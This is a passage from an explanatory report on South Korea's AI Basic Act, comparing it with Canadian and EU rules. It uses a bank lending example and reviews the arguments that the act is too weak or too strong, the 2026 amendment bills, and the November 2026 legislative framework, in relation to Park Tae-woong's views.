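Canada's main instrument is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and binds most federal departments. Before a department uses software to make or support a decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit, it must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system on one of four levels, based on how seriously it could affect people's rights, health or economic interests and how hard the effects would be to reverse. The duties increase with the level, and at the two highest levels a person must make the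 final decision. The department must also publish the assessment.

The directive is still in force, but Canada never passed its proposed law to regulate private companies. The bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025.

This model may now be the most useful to Park of the foreign ones in the book. It doesn't raise costs for start-ups that never sell to the state, and it doesn't depend on what the EU or the US does next. It also falls within Park's job on the presidential council, which concerns how public bodies adopt AI. The amended Korean act encourages those bodies to adopt AI faster but does not make impact assessments compulsory.

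## Is the AI Basic Act too weak or too strong, and where does Park stand?

Park does not appear to have published an assessment of the act. "AI Lecture 2025" came out before the act passed, so the criticism of Korean policy in its sixth lecture can apply at most to the earlier bills. Park lectured on AI policy and ethics in the summer of 2025, after the act passed but before it took effect, but the notices for those talks include no opinion on the new law. Park also seems not to have commented publicly since January 2026 on the definition of high-impact AI, the fines or the grace period. They may be discreet because they sit on the presidential council. Their silence doesn't show whether they think the act is too weak, too strong or about right.

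Several people named Park take part in this debate, so it is easy to credit Park Tae-woong with someone else's opinions. Park Sung-ho, who chairs the Korea Internet Corporations Association, wanted the rules delayed by three years, which is nearly the opposite of what Park Tae-woong's book argues. The legal scholar Sangchul Park is also a different person.

### A bank that screens loans with AI

Lending is one of the areas the act lists, so a bank is a good example of how much the law requires. Suppose a Korean bank's app uses another company's model to decide whether to lend to a customer. The bank is an operator because it offers a service built on someone else's AI, and it has to work out before launch whether the system is high-impact. Lee Kwang-wook advises a close look whenever AI makes or strongly influences a lending decision. For Lee, the practical issues are whether the company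 can trace and explain the grounds for a decision, whether the system is biased against a particular group, and whether people can supervise it properly.

The answer is less certain if a loan officer approves each decision. In January 2026, science ministry officials told Korean reporters that highly automated self-driving vehicles were about the only products in Korea that currently counted as high-impact, because a person still made the final decision in most other fields. On that reading, a bank could avoid the high-impact category by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. Lee's advice is more cautious, because software can strongly influence a decision that an employee formally makes.

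If the system does count as high-impact, the bank's position compares with that of a European bank as follows:

| | Korean act | EU act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell customers in advance that the service runs on AI | Tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them |
| Supervision | Risk plan, user-protection plan, human supervision, records | Competent human overseers, monitoring, system logs |
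| Effects on basic rights | "Make efforts" to have them assessed | Assess them before first use |
| Explanation | Have a way to explain results, as far as technically possible | Explain the system's role to a rejected applicant who asks |
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | December 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A European bank that built the system itself would have more obligations, including detailed technical documentation and a formal check that the system meets the act's requirements.

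For a bank with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million. The maximum Korean fine is about €17,500, which such a bank takes in every 55 seconds. The Korean bank can be fined directly for not telling customers about the AI, but it can be fined for poor supervision only if it disobeys an order to improve. It faces neither fine during the grace period.

Since 2020, an older Korean law, the Credit Information Act, has let people ask a lender to explain an automated credit assessment, submit information in their own favour and request a new calculation. These rights probably help a rejected applicant more than anything in the AI Basic Act.

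### The case that the act is too weak

If the bank buys the same software for its loan officers and customers never use it directly, the bank may count as a "user" of AI and have no duties under the act. The software's developer would have them all. Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, a campaign group, considers this the act's biggest problem. In an interview with Kim Seong-i on 5 January 2026, published as *'영향받는 자'의 권리* ("The rights of the affected"), Jang objects that the act exempts hospitals and companies that use AI directly. The people who most need protection, such as patients whose scans go through a cancer-detection tool or job applicants whom a hiring system ranks, are often neither developers nor users.

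Jang would give these people the right to find out whether an AI system had learned from their data, and to opt out. They could also demand an explanation of an algorithm's results, while companies would have to keep documents and regulators could investigate. Other rights would address AI's long-term effects in each field.

Defenders of the act can reply that it does mention affected people. Under Article 3, they should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. But this is a general principle, and violating it carries no fine. The better reply is that privacy and credit law already cover part of the gap. That works for loans, but these laws are harder to apply to hospital patients and to people whose rejection was only partly automated, because the privacy act's right to an explanation applies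 to fully automated decisions.

Jang also complains that the science ministry and industry rushed the act through without enough discussion with civil society, and wants the National Human Rights Commission and affected people to take part in impact assessments. The ministry has more technical expertise than the commission, which is a reason to involve it. But the ministry also promotes the industry, and its expertise alone doesn't justify leaving it in sole charge. Campaigners have had less influence than companies so far, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation notes that Korea's digital justice movement has not yet become a broad social movement.

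The problem is more serious when the state uses AI, because people cannot switch to another welfare office. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), a study of the act's limits in social security, Yang Seung-yeop finds that the act combines a European concern for basic rights with an American concern for industry, and leans towards industry. The act does count public services among its critical sectors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Even so, administrative-law scholars meeting on 1 September 2026 called for public bodies to be able to explain AI decisions and for citizens to be able to contest them, the Electronic Times reported in *공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야*. At the time, the government was planning AI agents that would, among other things, offer people welfare benefits they had not applied for. This is the part of the debate closest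 to Park's role on the council.

Critics also attack the act's enforcement. Kyoungsic Min, a lawyer at the privacy-compliance firm VeraSafe, summed up the draft decree of September 2025 in the title *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Firms like VeraSafe earn more when rules are strict, but the loan example supports Min's criticism of the fines. But companies at a National Assembly hearing in February 2025 worried about the ministry's power to investigate, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. A complaint is enough to start an investigation, and a bank might well fear an official finding of bias more than a fine of 30 million won.

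The objection that the act lacks bans is weaker in practice. In the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, Sönke Lund, who chairs the association's working group on AI, contrasts the act with the EU's, which prohibits eight practices, such as social scoring. Privacy law and the constitution would already hinder a Korean government that tried to score its citizens. A ban would still be clearer and would cost honest companies almost nothing.

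### The case that the act is too strong

Five days after the vote, the research institute of Park Sung-ho's industry association, whose members include Naver and Kakao, published a paper on "promotion laws that block industry". The institute warned that ambiguous rules could hold back the companies the act was supposed to help, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*.

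Some academics agreed. In March 2025 a group of 65 experts set out to propose amendments, the same newspaper reported in *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. The newspaper singled out "high-impact AI" and the requirement that AI be safe, reliable and accessible as too vague for companies to work with. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University and president of the Korean AI Law Association, led the group's general subcommittee. At a parliamentary hearing before the act passed, Choi had asked for special exceptions to speed up AI innovation, according to *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*.

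A company unsure about its product can ask the ministry for a ruling, which partly answers this objection but does little for a start-up that must wait for the ruling before it can launch. Both sides also complain about vagueness, because a bank may fear that the category covers its software and a rejected applicant may fear that it doesn't.

The two sides even object to the same definition. In October 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, sent the ministry comments on the draft decree. CCIA (2025) considered the term "AI business operator" too broad and wanted the decree to separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that integrate it into their own services. It also wanted "user" to mean the person who finally receives the product, rather than a business that integrates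 AI into a service. This would suit CCIA's members, since it would move some responsibility from developers to their business customers. It would also partly meet Jang's demand that companies which use AI on other people should answer for it. But a hospital that buys a finished diagnostic tool might still avoid responsibility, because it would be the final recipient.

Another criticism is that the act regulates the wrong things. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, praises the act's support for data infrastructure, industrial clusters and training. But in its report *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar call the regulatory mandates blunt. The report's Korean edition concludes that the computing threshold, the labelling rules and the high-impact category are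 more likely to create paperwork than real accountability.

ITIF is right that the computing threshold is a poor measure of risk. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, competed with the best American models of the time, yet it took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the draft decree's threshold of 10^26. A bank's credit-scoring model would need far less computation than that and could still discriminate against thousands of people. The threshold's defenders can say that it is easy to check and that Article 32 was meant only for the largest models, with other articles covering the bank. Those are fair reasons to have a threshold but weaker reasons to keep it fixed, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation.

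The speakers at the February 2025 hearing worried about watermarks. A film studio or game company may use AI for small parts of a work, and an AI label may make audiences think less of the whole. The option of machine-readable labels reduces this burden, except for deepfakes. Companies that sell in Europe now have to label AI-generated content there, so a Korean exemption would save them less than it once would have.

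The February hearing had produced a call for a grace period of two to three years. In April 2025 Park Sung-ho asked for the full three, telling reporters that "regulation is not always the solution", according to The Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*. Smaller firms did need more time. When Startup Alliance, which supports young companies, surveyed about 100 Korean AI start-ups in late 2025, only 2% had a plan for complying, partly because the government issued its decree late.

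The government gave industry some of what it wanted. At a confirmation hearing in July 2025, Bae Kyung-hoon, a former head of LG's AI research institute, backed suspending the fines, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*. The government introduced the grace period after Bae became science minister.

A longer delay would have had one real advantage, because by 2029 Korea could have learned from the first year of Europe's duties for high-risk AI. Stanford CDDRL's *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* raises a similar concern about going first. But Korea's fines are so small, and its ministry so reluctant to impose them, that the country risks little by starting early. It can also learn from its own companies in the meantime, if the ministry collects the evidence.

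### The bills of summer 2026

The science ministry has opened an early review of the act with industry, academics and civil society, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. Members of the National Assembly did not wait for the review and filed nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Ahn Se-jun (2026) describes these bills in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*.

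Several bills would make the law stricter. Kim Seong-won of the conservative People Power Party wants the state to be able to designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Officials could then designate a dangerous model regardless of how much computation was used to train it, which would address the weakness of the threshold but give them more discretion. Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do, and to manage the risks of connecting agents to outside systems. Chae Hyun-il, also a Democrat, would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before they use AI. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party would add systems that assign work or manage staff to the high-impact category, arguing that employers now use AI well beyond hiring. Another bill would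 have the government protect children and teenagers as a group vulnerable to AI.

Other bills would loosen or clarify the rules. Kim Woo-young, a Democrat, would drop the label for minor edits such as colour correction or generated backgrounds. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would split the labelling duty, with developers adding a machine-readable mark and service companies adding a visible one. Lee Hoon-ki, another Democrat, would state in the act that developers may train AI on non-personal data. Both main parties have members on each side of the dispute.

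Jeon's bill comes closest to Park's argument about discrimination, since a biased system can do as much harm in promotions as in recruitment. Kim Seong-won's bill covers the most powerful models, which also concern Park, but its purpose is security rather than openness. None of the bills Ahn Se-jun describes would make developers disclose their training data, and the lack of such disclosure is the complaint in Park's book that most clearly calls for new legislation. Lee Hoon-ki's bill would make training data easier to use but no easier to inspect. Although the bills address some of the same subjects as Park, Park doesn't appear to have endorsed any of them.

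The most ambitious proposal came on 2 September, when Cha Ji-ho, a Democrat, and 11 colleagues filed a bill for a separate act on AI and citizens' rights. ZDNet Korea reported that it would let people demand an explanation of an AI decision, object to it, have it reviewed and seek redress. A new subcommittee could investigate violations and order corrections. The bill would also entitle everyone to basic AI services and set up a presidential committee to oversee them. It addresses much of Jang's criticism, and its rights against public bodies would complement rules like those in the Canadian directive that Park appears to admire.

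### The November framework

The presidential council then adopted a policy that makes a separate act less likely. On 6 November 2026 it approved a "Korean AI legislative framework" for ministries to follow when they draft or amend laws, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*. The council was reacting to a sharp rise in bills that mentioned AI. Members of the current National Assembly had filed 477 in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous assembly's four years.

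Under the framework, ministries should first try to amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law. Defence and national security are exceptions because the act doesn't cover them, and AI data centres may also get their own law. For companies, the aim is to clarify existing rules rather than add duties. But if misuse of AI poses a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights, and existing laws cannot deal with it, the government should legislate quickly.

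It is debatable whether Cha's bill qualifies for that exception. The council could say that the privacy and credit acts already provide for explanations, so the National Assembly should extend those acts. Jang could answer that years of such piecemeal protection have left gaps in coverage for patients and job applicants. The framework guides ministries, so the assembly can pass the bill even if it doesn't qualify.

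Ha Jung-woo, the council's vice-chair, presided over the meeting. The framework is much closer to the narrower laws that Ha favoured in 2024 than to the broad regulation Park's book calls for. Its promise to act quickly against threats to basic rights overlaps with Park's concerns, but that promise applies only once the danger is real, whereas Park wanted rules before AI had spread into everything. Government and private members both attended, according to the Electronic Times's *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다* (2026). The council's approval doesn't show what Park, one of many private members, thought of the framework.
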